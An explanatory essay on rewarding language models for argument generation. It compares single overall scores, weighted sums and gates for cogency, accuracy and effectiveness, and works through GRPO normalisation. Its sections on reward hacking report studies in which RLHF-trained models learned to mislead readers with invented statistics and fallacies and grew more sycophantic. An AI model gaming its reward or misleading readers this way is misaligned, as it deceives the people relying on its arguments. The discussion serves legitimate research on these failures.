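# Separate rewards for logical cogency and rhetorical effectiveness in argument generation

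## What cogency, accuracy and effectiveness are, and how argument generators are trained

Argument generation is the task of writing text that gives reasons for or against a claim. To improve a language model at this task, developers have it write arguments, score them, and adjust the model to write more like those that scored well. The score can be a single number for how convincing an argument is overall, or separate numbers for the strength of its reasoning, the truth of its facts and its effect on readers.

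Take two arguments about an imaginary street.

> The council should lower the limit on Mill Road from 30 to 20 miles an hour. Drivers have hit eleven people there in five years, nine of them at the school crossing, and a pedestrian is much more likely to survive a collision at 20 than at 30. The change would add less than a minute to the drive.

> Last March a driver on Mill Road killed Anna, who was seven and on her way to school. Her mother still lays a place for her at dinner. The people who drive down that road do not care who they kill. How many more empty chairs before the council lowers the limit to 20?

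If the accident figures and the account of Anna's death are both true, the figures are directly relevant to what a lower limit would achieve. The argument about Anna makes a hasty generalisation from one driver to everyone who uses the road, and without that step it describes little more than a single death. If seven out of ten readers still find the argument about Anna more convincing, a convincingness score based on their answers will rank the weaker reasoning higher. The score also won't record why they chose it. They may have missed the generalisation, forgiven it, or simply felt for the mother.

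Some existing labels of argument quality seem to track effectiveness more than cogency. In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) judged that one well-known set of crowdsourced convincingness labels reflects rhetorical effectiveness. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) reports that the makers of another dataset scored 100 of its arguments on separate dimensions and found that their general quality labels correlated most with effectiveness. The second sample is small, and cogent arguments persuade people too, so neither finding shows that readers prefer bad reasoning.

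### The taxonomy of argument quality

Wachsmuth and colleagues drew their dimensions from a survey of argumentation theory that reaches back to Aristotle. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) calls their taxonomy the most often adopted in the field. It has three main dimensions, which are divided into eleven sub-dimensions. An argument is cogent if it has acceptable premises that are relevant to its conclusion and sufficient to draw it. Argumentation is effective if it persuades the target audience of the author's stance or strengthens existing agreement. It is reasonable if it contributes enough to resolving the issue, in a way that the audience accepts.

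| Main dimension | Sub-dimension | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Local acceptability | Each premise is rationally worthy of belief |
| Cogency | Local relevance | Each premise counts for or against the conclusion |
| Cogency | Local sufficiency | The premises together make it rational to draw the conclusion |
| Effectiveness | Credibility | The author comes across as worthy of belief |
| Effectiveness | Emotional appeal | The text creates emotions that open the audience to the arguments |
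| Effectiveness | Clarity | The language is correct and largely unambiguous, without needless complexity or digression |
| Effectiveness | Appropriateness | The style supports credibility and emotion, and is in proportion to the issue |
| Effectiveness | Arrangement | The issue, the arguments and the conclusion come in the right order |
| Reasonableness | Global acceptability | The audience accepts both the choice of arguments and the way the author states them |
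| Reasonableness | Global relevance | The text helps people to reach an ultimate conclusion on the issue |
| Reasonableness | Global sufficiency | The text rebuts the counter-arguments that one can anticipate |

"Local" dimensions concern a single argument and its premises, and "global" dimensions concern its place in the wider debate. A fallacy is a failure on one or more of these dimensions. For example, the generalisation about Mill Road's drivers fails on local sufficiency. The argument about Anna may still do very well on emotional appeal and clarity. The argument from accident figures answers one likely objection, the delay to drivers, but not others, such as traffic moving to the side streets. Such omissions are common. When three experts scored 304 argumentative texts from online debates for Wachsmuth and colleagues, only one text earned the top mark for global sufficiency by majority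 vote.

The fifteenth dimension is overall quality, which *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) describes as a subjective weighting of the other fourteen. Two graders could therefore agree on all fourteen and still disagree about which argument is better. The main dimensions are not independent even in theory, because good reasoning is one of Aristotle's means of persuasion, alongside the speaker's credibility and the appeal to emotion. In practice, graders find cogency and effectiveness hard to distinguish.

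### Why accuracy needs a place of its own

Logicians have an older and stricter standard than cogency, called soundness. An argument is sound if its premises are true and it is deductively valid, which means that the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. "All roads with a school have a limit of 20; Mill Road has a school; so Mill Road has a limit of 20" is valid even if the first premise is false. The argument from accident figures is not valid, since someone could accept every premise and still prefer a footbridge. Most arguments in ordinary language are likewise defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn them. Cogency suits them better because it replaces validity with sufficiency.

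It also replaces truth with acceptability because, as Wachsmuth and colleagues explain, truth is often unclear. This is sensible for a theory of debate, but it means that a text generator can raise its cogency score by inventing a plausible number. If drivers had hit two people on Mill Road instead of eleven, a reader without access to the police records would still have fair reason to believe the precise figure of eleven from an author who seemed to know the street. The premise would be acceptable but false.

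The experts' own corpus contains something close to a real case. One text in favour of banning plastic water bottles includes the claim that "big companies get 1000% of the profit", which cannot be literally true. Two of the three experts still gave the text the top mark for local acceptability. The error did not lower their marks, though they were grading the text as a whole and may well have read the figure as a loose way of saying that the profits are large.

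Factual accuracy is whether the checkable statements in an argument are true, and a grader has to check them against the world, whatever the audience believes. In the evaluation of *ARGUS* (2026), a system for generating arguments, a language model scores each text separately for persuasiveness, coherence and factual accuracy, and also compares the texts in pairs. Accuracy alone is not enough either, since every checkable statement in the argument about Anna is true. In what follows, "sound" means both cogent and factually accurate. This is looser than the logician's term, because it does not require deductive validity.

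### From a judge's verdict to a trained model

In training, the language model is called the policy. Given a prompt, such as an instruction to argue for a lower speed limit, it assigns a probability to every possible text and writes one by sampling. The reward is a number given to the finished text, and training adjusts the policy to increase it. That number is based on the verdict of a judge, which can be a person, a model fitted to people's choices, or another language model following written instructions.

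Judges usually compare. Wachsmuth, in *Assessment of the Quality of Argumentation*, a set of lecture slides, notes that saying which of two arguments is better is often much easier than placing one on a scale. Each comparison yields a preference pair, one chosen text and one rejected. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual way of turning such pairs into numbers, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every text a score r and assumes that

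P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

Only the difference between the scores matters. If seven readers in ten prefer Anna's argument, its score should be higher by the natural logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85. Developers train a reward model, a language model that outputs a single number, on many thousands of pairs to score chosen texts higher than rejected ones. It can then score arguments that nobody has compared, and those scores also reflect whatever led readers to choose Anna's argument.

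Reinforcement learning is the next step. The policy writes arguments, the reward model or judge scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of texts that did well and lowers that of texts that did badly. Left alone, this can carry the policy a long way from the fluent model it started as, towards text that scores highly and reads as nonsense. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift. The policy π maximises

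average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is a frozen reference copy, usually the starting model, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two have moved apart. It is the average, over texts that the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that π and π₀ give to the text. A text that has become twice as likely contributes about 0.69. A larger β keeps the policy closer to home. But the penalty measures distance only. A drift towards touching anecdotes costs as much as an equally large drift towards better evidence.

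Many current systems score several answers to the same prompt against each other. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for mathematics problems, with 64 answers to each question. The reward of each answer becomes an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose that four arguments about Mill Road receive rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.29, so the advantages are roughly 1.37, 0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. Training makes the first two arguments more likely and the last two less likely, in proportion to their advantages. Because each advantage is relative to the group, the most appealing argument gets a positive one even if all four are unsound.

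De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, applied a version of this to moral argument. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and asked a small open model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue each one from five ethical standpoints, such as utilitarianism, which made 780 prompts. The policy wrote eight arguments for each prompt. The same model then judged all 28 pairs of arguments, each in both orders, because language models sometimes favour whichever text comes first. If the verdict changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. From these 56 judgments, they computed a strength for each argument using a relative of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties. A further term penalised arguments that were long compared with the others in their group of eight.

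De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues calculated each argument's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other seven arguments from its own reward. They left out the division by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences when all the answers to a prompt score nearly alike. Lambert shows that, without this division, subtracting the average of the others gives the same result as subtracting the average of the whole group and multiplying by a constant (8/7 for a group of eight).

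The judge reasoned through all fifteen dimensions of the taxonomy, then gave four verdicts on each pair, for logic, rhetoric, dialectic and overall quality. The researchers used only the overall verdict as the reward and kept the other three as diagnostics, so the policy was not trained on them.

### Reward hacking

A policy hacks its reward when it raises its score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a standard example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and closes its cameras. Similarly, an argument generator would be hacking its reward if it learned to write about dead children whatever the topic.

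In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They distinguish the proxy, which is the reward used in training, from the true reward, and call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all possible policies, a proxy that differs from the true reward can be unhackable only if one of the two is constant, and so useless as a target. This applies to both cogency and convincingness scores, since both are proxies. However, the result shows only that some change of policy could raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, and training with a drift penalty reaches only policies close to the starting model.

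*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a test that is easier to apply, under which hacking has occurred when the trained policy earns less true reward than the policy it started from. A generator that becomes more convincing while its share of sound arguments stays level has hacked its reward under the broader definition, but not under this test. The choice of definition therefore affects how to interpret an experiment that reports neither a loss nor a gain in quality.

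Lambert reproduces an experiment that shows how soon a policy can start to overfit its reward model. Researchers split a set of preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model no longer carried over to the other. Because both models learned from the same sort of human preference, the test can detect overfitting to one model but not a weakness that both share, such as a tendency to score stories like Anna's too highly.

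### Four views and where they part

There are four views on how to reward arguments in the face of this problem.

- One overall score is enough, because a capable judge already takes reasoning and truth into account when it compares whole arguments.
- Developers should score cogency, accuracy and effectiveness separately and train on a weighted sum, so that each quality has its own pull on the policy.
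- Soundness should be a condition, in the form of a constraint or a gate, so that no amount of persuasive effect can make up for its absence.
- Extra scores from the same kind of judge add little, and training should instead use known answers or an opponent that gains when an argument is wrong, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where one debater wins if the other's answer is incorrect.

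They disagree on three factual questions. The first is whether human or machine graders can tell cogency from effectiveness. If they can't, a weighted sum and a gate both rely on the same mixed judgment, recorded as two scores. The second is whether making arguments more persuasive makes them less accurate. If persuasiveness and accuracy rise together, a single score does little harm. The third is whether a policy that receives a separate soundness signal writes sounder arguments, or only arguments that look sounder to the judge providing the signal.

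## The case for one overall score

The simplest way to reward an argument generator is to ask the judge which of two arguments is better overall and train on the answer. A competent judge can mark down the argument about Anna for generalizing from one driver to all the others without scoring cogency separately. This design assumes that a verdict on the whole text already reflects cogency, accuracy and effectiveness, even if they are distinct qualities, and that splitting up the verdict would do more harm than good.

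### Why one verdict might be enough

One reason to use a single score is that the qualities overlap. Relevant and sufficient premises usually make an argument more persuasive, so a judge who scores three qualities may record one impression three times. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) reports an example from the marking of second-language learners. One rater's overall marks correlated at 0.76 with the reference scores for "logicality", while the same rater's logicality marks correlated at 0.72. One possible explanation is a halo effect, in which a general impression of the learner influences the score for every trait, and this would allow a judge to predict logic scores quite well without assessing the logic.

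Tests of language models as essay graders give mixed evidence for using one overall score. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), agreement with human graders was highest on a dataset with one overall score per essay, but separate scores did better on another dataset. The datasets differed in both essays and scoring, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either.

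One verdict also spares the developer the choice of weights. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared the two options on questions in medicine and science. For each question a language model wrote a checklist of 7 to 20 criteria. In one version of the training, the judge ticked off each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted share that the answer met:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

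where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. In the other version, the judge read the whole checklist and returned a single rating from 1 to 10.

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. An answer that misses an essential point can therefore make up the full loss by meeting one important criterion and one optional one. The single rating gave the best results overall. The researchers concluded that fixed weighted sums can be brittle, though they are easier to inspect.

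Even well-chosen weights may not have the intended effect. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may score good answers far above bad ones on one criterion but only slightly above them on another. Suppose that cogent arguments score 0.6 for cogency and weak ones 0.4, while effective arguments score 0.9 for effectiveness and dull ones 0.1. With equal weights, the policy gains four times as much reward for making a dull argument effective as for making a weak one cogent.

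A badly designed sum of separate scores can make a model's answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a small model trained on a weighted sum of clinical criteria learned to write very long answers that met more of the criteria but buried the important advice. Its score on a second set of criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Training on a single overall score for the same list recovered nearly 40% of that loss, but the model still ended up well below where it had started. These were also medical answers, for which a checklist can name the facts a good reply needs, and such a list would be much harder to write for an argument about a speed limit.

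A single overall score can still rest on explicit criteria, and scores given without them do badly. On 1,000 clinical conversations that Gunjal and colleagues held out of training, a model trained on a plain rating from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%. The score was 32.0% when a checklist supported the rating, and 35.9% when the checklist was drawn from a reference answer. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) argues that an overall verdict combines several judgments in one step, which makes it sensitive to the wording of the prompt. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), language models rated single answers without a reference. Their ratings of the same answer varied between attempts and clustered near the top of the scale.

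The best version of the design therefore has the judge work through named criteria, compare two arguments instead of rating one, and only then give a single verdict.

### The self-judged tournament

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind based their training on this version. They also hope that a model that practises arguing well will get better at moral judgment too.

A larger model, Gemma-4 31B, found the dilemmas in novels such as *Les Misérables* and wrote each situation and its two competing duties as logical formulas. A solver kept a dilemma only if it was possible to fulfil either duty but not both. This removed cases with an easy compromise and left 156 of the 185 candidates for training.

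In the tournament, the judge compared the policy's eight arguments for each prompt in pairs. It gave verdicts on logic, rhetoric and dialectic, which correspond to cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness, but only its overall verdicts counted towards the reward. The policy and judge shared the same weights, so every update changed both.

To turn the overall verdicts into strengths, the researchers used the Rao-Kupper model, which adds a term for ties to the Bradley-Terry formula:

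P(a beats b) = exp(s(a)) / (exp(s(a)) + ν × exp(s(b))), with ν greater than 1.

If ν were 2, two equally strong arguments would each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time. Ties matter here because the judge's reversals produced so many of them, and a tie provides little information about which argument the policy should imitate.

This was one of the researchers' reasons for rewarding only the overall verdict. They had tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments from IBM-ArgQ-30k, a dataset with crowdsourced ratings of argument quality, and showed it every pair in both orders. The small judge left 33.5% of the pairs undecided on overall quality, nearly always because its verdict changed with the order. It left more pairs undecided on each separate dimension, and the most on logic. The researchers also thought the overall verdict represented all three dimensions,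 so they saw no need for the separate verdicts.

When the small judge picked a winner, it was the argument with the higher human rating 78.5% of the time. This share was about 55% for pairs whose human ratings were close and 93% for those whose ratings were furthest apart. The 31B model did only slightly better, at 80.4%, but left far fewer pairs undecided (10.7%). It also agreed with each of the three experts who had graded the corpus of Wachsmuth and colleagues about as well as they agreed with one another, but it did not supply the rewards.

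The validation gives some support to the claim that the dimensions overlap. On pairs where the small judge reached an overall verdict, its verdict on rhetoric was the same 93.7% of the time, on dialectic 90.0% and on logic 82.4%. In nearly all the mismatches, the judge was undecided on the separate dimension, and it preferred the other argument in at most 1.2% of pairs. A reward for logic alone would therefore seldom have pushed the policy in the opposite direction from the overall score.

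But the judge gave all four verdicts at once, at the end of a single chain of reasoning, so they are not independent, and a halo effect would produce the same agreement. If the judge had to assess logic in a separate pass, without giving an overall verdict, its verdicts on logic might differ from the others more often. The human ratings are also overall scores. A judge that matches them reflects what people think of an argument as a whole, so it will overlook a hasty generalisation if people do.

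The advantage in decisiveness also shrank, as the small judge left 47.3% of all pairs undecided after training. On the pairs it could decide both before and after training, it agreed with the human ratings equally often. The model had become less steady as a judge of arguments, although the next tests showed that, as a policy, it had become steadier in its own moral verdicts.

### Steadier verdicts without better judgment

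De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the trained policy on three sets of moral questions that it had not seen in training.

| Test | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoralChoice, 680 ambiguous scenarios | Verdict reverses when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| ELEPHANT, 1,391 posts asking for advice | Model sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story (moral sycophancy) | 45.3% | 44.0% |
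| ELEPHANT | Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| MORABLES, 709 fables | Model picks the correct moral out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The policy became much more consistent, but that doesn't show its answers were right, and on the other measures it stayed level or got worse. The fall on fables was small but statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 4.8 points. The figures for framing are the least reliable in the table because each model graded its own replies. Framing acceptance also rose when the 31B model graded them instead, but it was far more common (54.3% before training and 58.6% after).

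Four well-chosen examples in the prompt also made the original model more consistent without any training. They cut its reversals to 2.1% and its moral sycophancy to 26.8%, but raised its acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%.

The researchers suggest that one habit explains both the firmness and the pliability. A policy rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to reach one, and the easiest premise to start from is whatever the user has just said. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, it matters for soundness, because an argument built on the user's unexamined premise can be clear, orderly and decisive and still fail on local acceptability.

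Someone who favours a single score could fairly object to the choice of test. The training prompts instructed the policy to argue strictly from one ethical school and presented the facts of the dilemma as given. Nothing in the prompts rewarded questioning those facts, but the tests measured whether the policy questioned them. Such training might not improve the policy's judgment, however many scores the judge returned.

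The policy also wrote differently on its second pass through the dilemmas. It used "must" and "should" far more often than on the first pass, gave fewer reasons introduced by "because" and made fewer concessions. Arguments with more of these words of obligation tended to earn higher rewards than others in their group. This seems to fit the familiar complaint that one overall score rewards style.

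The judge's unused verdicts complicate that reading. On human-written arguments, the small judge's overall verdict had matched its verdict on rhetoric most often, but on the policy's arguments it was most closely related to the verdict on dialectic. Across 144 groups of eight, the overall reward had an average rank correlation of 0.94 with the verdicts on dialectic, 0.68 with those on logic and 0.53 with those on rhetoric. Going by these verdicts, the policy was earning its reward mainly by helping to resolve the issue, and least by being persuasive.

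That account is uncertain. Under the dialectic prompt, the judge assesses whether an argument helps to resolve the issue acceptably, and a text full of "must" may look more like a resolution than one full of "although". No human graded the policy's arguments, so the study can't show whether the reasoning improved or the judge mistook a firmer tone for better reasoning. It also didn't measure factual accuracy.

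Two further training runs used the overall verdict as the reward too. One also trained the policy's private reasoning, and the other replaced the dilemmas from novels with machine-written ones. Both produced models that were more consistent but no better at judging, and more sycophantic than the main run's model. All this counts against the idea that practice in arguing, rewarded with one score, improves moral judgment in a small model. It doesn't show that a reward with a separate term for logic would have done better, because the experiment didn't test one.

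### An older experiment with known answers

Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so the DeepMind study could not count convincing arguments for wrong conclusions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks that made such a count possible. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward learned from people's choices. In the task closest to argument generation, a policy based on Llama-2-7B chose one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for it.

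The researchers tried two reward models that each returned a single number. One imitated people's judgments of arguments about such stories. The other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. Afterwards, 35 paid readers had three minutes with the story and the argument to decide which option was correct.

Training raised the share of answers that readers approved by 6.0 points with the first reward model and 9.4 with the second, but it barely raised the share that were correct. On questions that the model answered wrongly both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. The share rose similarly, from 29.6% to 47.9%, on a programming task that rewarded passing two simple tests.

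The arguments suggest how this happened. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, arguments defended one side throughout, supported it with invented or selectively chosen evidence, and contained subtler causal fallacies. In an argument about open-access publishing, the model made up statistics that were acceptable to a hurried reader, and one reader accepted the wrong answer because of them.

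Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against a single score for approval, but a later review of the code by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models were never given the story. They received only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could reward only how plausible the argument sounded. The training code also cut the policy's stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. When the reviewers repeated the original training, the policy ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, almost every time. Because it could not learn to answer correctly, it could raise its reward only by improving the argument.

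The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They said that people with only a few minutes can't check a long text either, and that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the published paper never mentioned the missing text.

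The reply is reasonable for the judge, since many real judges can't look things up. It is weaker for the policy, because a developer who wants correct answers would not normally hide the material needed to find them.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the story task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full text, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they removed the full text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell, so they say the reward hacking had disappeared. Under the broader definition, however, it is also hacking when the reward rises and accuracy stays flat.

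The corrected run supports a single score more strongly than anything in the DeepMind study. One score was enough to make the policy much more accurate, provided that the judge had access to the evidence. A separate accuracy score would not have fixed the original experiment, because a judge without the story cannot assess accuracy. But the score in the corrected run did not measure convincingness alone. The reward model was told to consider whether the answer was correct and was shown which quotations matched the story word for word, so part of the fact-checking was done before it gave a score.

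The rerun covered only one of the three original set-ups. It measured whether the chosen option was right, not whether the argument for it was cogent, and a policy can give a bad argument for the correct option. Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the study with human readers. At the end of training, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and no one has tested whether those had become more convincing.

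## The case for separate rewards added together with weights

Instead of asking for one verdict, a developer can score cogency, accuracy and effectiveness separately and add up the results:

R = w₁ × cogency + w₂ × accuracy + w₃ × effectiveness.

The weights are positive and usually add up to 1. If a policy becomes more persuasive during training, the separate scores show whether its reasoning improved or got worse. The weights also make the developer's priorities explicit. A school that wants a debating tutor might give cogency twice the weight of effectiveness, and a parent who disagrees can see that ratio and object to it.

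Supporters also want to use the best available grader for each quality. A program with access to police records could check the figures about Mill Road, a language model could look for gaps in the reasoning, and a panel of readers could report whether they had changed their minds. Partly for this reason, Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, rewarded specific desired properties of the text instead of general human preference. They point out that classifiers trained on human labels already exist for many such properties.

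### Weights as exchange rates

The ratio between two weights determines how much of one reward makes up for a loss in the other. With equal weights, a policy that scores 0.1 lower on accuracy and 0.1 higher on effectiveness receives the same total reward.

Suppose accuracy is the share of an argument's checkable statements that are true. The argument from accident figures makes four such statements, so inflating the number of collisions lowers its accuracy from 1 to 0.75. If the more alarming number raises the scores for cogency and effectiveness by 0.15 each, the false version earns more reward under equal weights. To prevent this, the developer would have to make the accuracy weight more than 1.2 times each of the others, and a more alarming false figure might require a higher weight still. The training records would at least show the fall in accuracy. But a developer who thinks no false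 figure is acceptable, however much it raises the other scores, needs a constraint or a gate instead of a weight.

A second difficulty remains even when every score is correct. To illustrate it, we can leave accuracy aside, give cogency a weight of w and effectiveness a weight of 1 − w, and compare three arguments.

| Argument | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, careful but dull | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.5w |
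| B, stirring but weak | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.95 − 0.65w |
| C, decent on both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

B gets the highest reward when w is below about 0.48, and A does when w is above that. At the crossing point, both get about 0.64, still more than C. No value of w gives C the highest reward, so a developer who wants the policy to write arguments like C can't achieve that by adjusting w.

This happens because a weighted sum scores a mixture of extremes as if it were a compromise. A policy that wrote A half the time and B half the time would average 0.6 for cogency and 0.675 for effectiveness. That equals C on cogency and beats it on effectiveness, so the mixture earns at least as much as C under any weights, and either A or B must earn at least as much as the mixture. On a graph of the two scores, C lies below the line from A to B, and no weighted sum is highest at a point below that line. If C scored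 0.7 for effectiveness, it would lie above the line and win for any w between about 0.45 and 0.50.

The drift penalty makes the switch from B to A more gradual. The policy that maximises reward minus β times the drift multiplies each text's original probability by exp(R/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the three arguments were equally likely before training, with w = 0.48 and β = 0.1, the trained policy would write C about a quarter of the time, down from a third. Training therefore moves the policy away from the compromise even with the penalty.

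### Why the stated weights can mislead

Even a developer who chooses weights for the right trade-off between cogency and effectiveness may not get that trade-off, because the score that varies more has more influence on training. GRPO does not correct this, since it divides every combined reward in a group by the same standard deviation.

The effect is easy to see in a group of four arguments, with a weight of 0.5 on each score.

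| Argument | Cogency | Effectiveness | Advantage if the sum is normalised | Advantage if each score is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogent and effective | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.21 | 1 |
| Weak but effective | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Cogent but dull | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.73 | 0 |
| Weak and dull | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.21 | −1 |

When GRPO normalises the sum, training makes the weak but effective argument more likely and the cogent but dull one less likely, although the developer meant the two qualities to count equally. *Decomposer* (2026), which describes a system that turns musical scores into computer programs, also warns that components that vary a lot can dominate the advantage whatever the intended weights. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would restore the balance in this group, but no fixed weights will keep it, because the spread of the reward scores differs between prompts and changes as the policy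 improves.

*GDPO* (2026) proposes calculating a separate advantage for each score, using the formula that GRPO applies to the sum. The developer then multiplies these advantages by the weights and adds them. Finally, the developer rescales the totals across the whole training batch so that they do not grow with the number of scores. In the example, the two mixed arguments now tie at zero, as they should with equal weights.

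Separate normalisation also preserves a distinction that GRPO loses. Suppose one answer in a pair meets neither of two requirements, and the better answer meets either one or both. GRPO normalises the sum of the rewards, so it gives the better answer the same advantage in both cases, a problem that the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls reward collapse. GDPO gives the better answer an advantage of 0.71 if it meets one requirement and 1.41 if it meets both.

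In a test of calling software tools, GDPO did better than GRPO on both the correctness and format of the calls. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses the same method to train a model that searches for information before it answers. These tasks have fairly clear criteria, and the method may be less reliable for arguments. If eight arguments are about equally cogent, differences in their scores may be mostly grading error. Dividing by the scores' small standard deviation then gives those errors as much influence as real differences in effectiveness.

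Normalisation does not help argument C either. In a group of A, B and C, it moves the switch between A and B from a weight of 0.48 to about 0.50, and C's advantage is never above zero.

Developers can also change the weights during training. Ziegenbein and colleagues cite a method by de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) that does this when a model has to write in several styles at once. For arguments, a developer could raise the weight on cogency whenever the average cogency score fell below a target, which comes close to a constraint. This can correct a policy that has drifted too far towards B. But the reward is still a weighted sum at every step, so if A, B and C were the only options, A or B would score highest each time.

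### How much the choice of weights matters

Four systems that write or rewrite arguments use weighted sums as their reward. None scores cogency or accuracy separately, so they provide evidence about how weights behave but not about whether weights keep arguments sound.

Ziegenbein and colleagues tried the widest range. Their policy, a small language model called Alpaca, rewrote arguments from online debates that people had marked as inappropriate because they were abusive, careless or hard to follow. The reward had two terms, each between 0 and 1. A classifier scored the appropriateness of the rewrite, and a second model scored its similarity in meaning to the original. The researchers trained four versions with different weights and tested them on 225 arguments. They also paid people to write their own versions, and 15 raters compared the results in pairs. (The published formula attaches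 the varying weight to similarity, but the names of the models and their results show that it applied to appropriateness.)

| Weight on appropriateness | Rewrites the classifier accepts | Similarity to the original | Average rank out of six (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37.3% | 0.81 | 5.15 |
| 0.5 | 82.7% | 0.47 | 4.01 |
| 0.6 | 93.3% | 0.36 | 2.43 |
| 1.0 | 96.0% | 0.25 | 1.89 |
| Human rewriters | 77.3% | 0.39 | 3.18 |

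A small change in the weights, from 0.4 to 0.6, raised the share of acceptable rewrites by 56 percentage points and more than halved the similarity. Raters who scored each rewrite separately ranked the four versions in the same order on both qualities, so the policy was not merely exploiting the classifier.

Equal weights produced a better compromise here than mixing the two neighbouring versions would. Using the 0.4 version for a quarter of the arguments and the 0.6 version for the rest would give the same average similarity, but only about 79% of the rewrites would be acceptable. The equal-weight version therefore lies above the line between its neighbours, unlike argument C.

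Raters placed the version trained on appropriateness alone first for 44.9% of the arguments. They placed the equal-weight compromise first for only 2.7%, although it did best on the researchers' own combined measure of appropriateness, similarity and fluency. The researchers had briefed the raters on appropriateness, which may have influenced their choices. The raters also judged as readers, and the people who wrote the original arguments might have ranked the versions very differently, since some raters noticed that rewrites had softened or even reversed the author's position. Comparing several weightings shows the trade-offs between them, but someone still has to decide whose preferences should guide the choice.

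Neither term measures soundness. Wachsmuth and colleagues classify appropriateness under effectiveness in their taxonomy, and the similarity term rewards the policy for keeping the original's content, including its errors. One argument in the test set claims that Hitler invaded Poland in 1932, seven years too early. The researchers print five machine rewrites of it, one from the untrained model and four from the trained versions, and all five keep the false date. The version trained on appropriateness alone also drops the argument's main demand, that members of the Bush administration stand trial for war crimes, and adds a vague remark about justice for "the German and British leaders".

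### A gate inside the sum

Two years later, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, replaced full rewrites with separate edits that an author could accept or reject. Their reward is

R = α × appropriateness of the edited argument + (1 − α) × share of edits that pass.

The researchers measure appropriateness after applying only the edits that preserve the meaning of the sentence, keep it fluent and follow the patterns of deletion and replacement found in human editing. This adds a pass/fail test to the sum, so an edit that distorts the meaning gets no reward for making the argument more polite.

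They used an α of 0.5 in all their experiments, without tuning it. They say that α mainly affects how fast training converges and has little influence on the final result, but their experiments don't test this. If they are right, the weights matter much less than in the earlier system, probably because the three tests now limit how far an edit can stray.

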